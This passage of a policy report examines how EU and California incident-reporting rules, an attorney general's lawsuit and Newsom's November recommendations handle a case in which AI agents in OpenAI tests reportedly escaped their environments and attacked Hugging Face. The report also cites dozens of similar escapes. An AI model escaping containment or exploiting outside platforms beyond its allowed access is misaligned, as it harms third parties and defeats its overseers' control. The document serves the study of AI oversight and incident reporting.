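OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that it may not have had to, because the attack caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. The AI Office nevertheless judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Although it was doubtful that the definition covered the attack, the AI Office had a report to examine and a reason to ask for more information. The California agency testified that no report was due, so it had no similar basis for asking.

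The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa applications by saying that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. At the end of November, still no federal law clearly required a report. Cal OES might one day consider accepting the voluntary practices in place of California's rules, if their reporting standards are strict enough.

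### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face.

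The state also says OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. It is seeking civil penalties and a court order to change the company's practices, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened.

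Neither news account mentions a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule. Bonta may have agreed with Cal OES about the threshold, or seen no reason to risk part of his case on the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". The older laws avoid that problem, since he doesn't have to fit the attack into any of the four clauses to prove a nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law also allows penalties for each violation, so the state need not rely mainly on SB 53's penalty for a late report, which is capped at $1 million.

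The lawsuit could still produce the information that a reporting law is meant to supply. If the case continues, the state's lawyers can demand the internal messages from May and question the engineers who wrote them. But that would happen many months after the event, in a proceeding where OpenAI has a strong incentive to admit as little as possible.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of others. His figure is an allegation and probably includes incidents of very different seriousness. But if it is right and none of the incidents hurt anyone, it gives a rough idea of how many incidents a harm-based trigger can leave out.

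### The November recommendations

Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September. His order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, including the shutdown requirement (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

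The California proposals would expand what developers must report to government agencies and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates.

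The 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's and Illinois's. Counted from 20 July, it would have expired on 22 July. But SB 53's definition, not its deadline, kept the Hugging Face attack outside the law's scope. If legislators shortened the deadline and left the definition alone, OpenAI could make the same argument about the deception clause, only sooner. A 48-hour period that still started when a developer "discovers" an incident could also begin weeks after the first good evidence.

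The expansion of reportable events therefore matters more, but the governor's announcement doesn't define it. The announcement cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so the governor presumably wants such cases reported. GovAI's wording would be a reasonable starting point, since it names near misses and models under evaluation.

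The 24-hour rule also needs careful drafting. SB 53's present emergency notice can apply when only one person is in danger. If the new rule replaced that trigger with imminent *catastrophic* risk, as currently defined, a danger to 10 people might no longer qualify. But a developer might have to warn the state about a bioweapon before its release, which current law doesn't clearly require. Legislators could cover both cases by adding the new trigger and keeping the old one.

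Other recommendations would help the state learn about incidents a company decided not to report. Independent auditors would test models during training and after release, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor with access in May might have asked about the irregular activity while it was still going on.

### Bills since November

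Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and wants the changes made before then. On 23 November he said that his administration had drafted legislation (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He said his successor could pass the rules five or six months later, but the state would be "better off getting them done in the next 30 days" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

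On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but he did not name them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) describes two related proposals. Senator Josh Becker's would regulate the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney's would set safety standards and require evaluations. Neither description mentions a new definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom also planned an executive order that would let agencies start preparing before any bill passed.

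California lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, when the new legislature is sworn in. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting". A law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, according to CalMatters, but Becerra would probably have to call the session. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. SB 53's current definition will therefore probably apply throughout 2027 unless lawmakers change it in a special session or through an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote.
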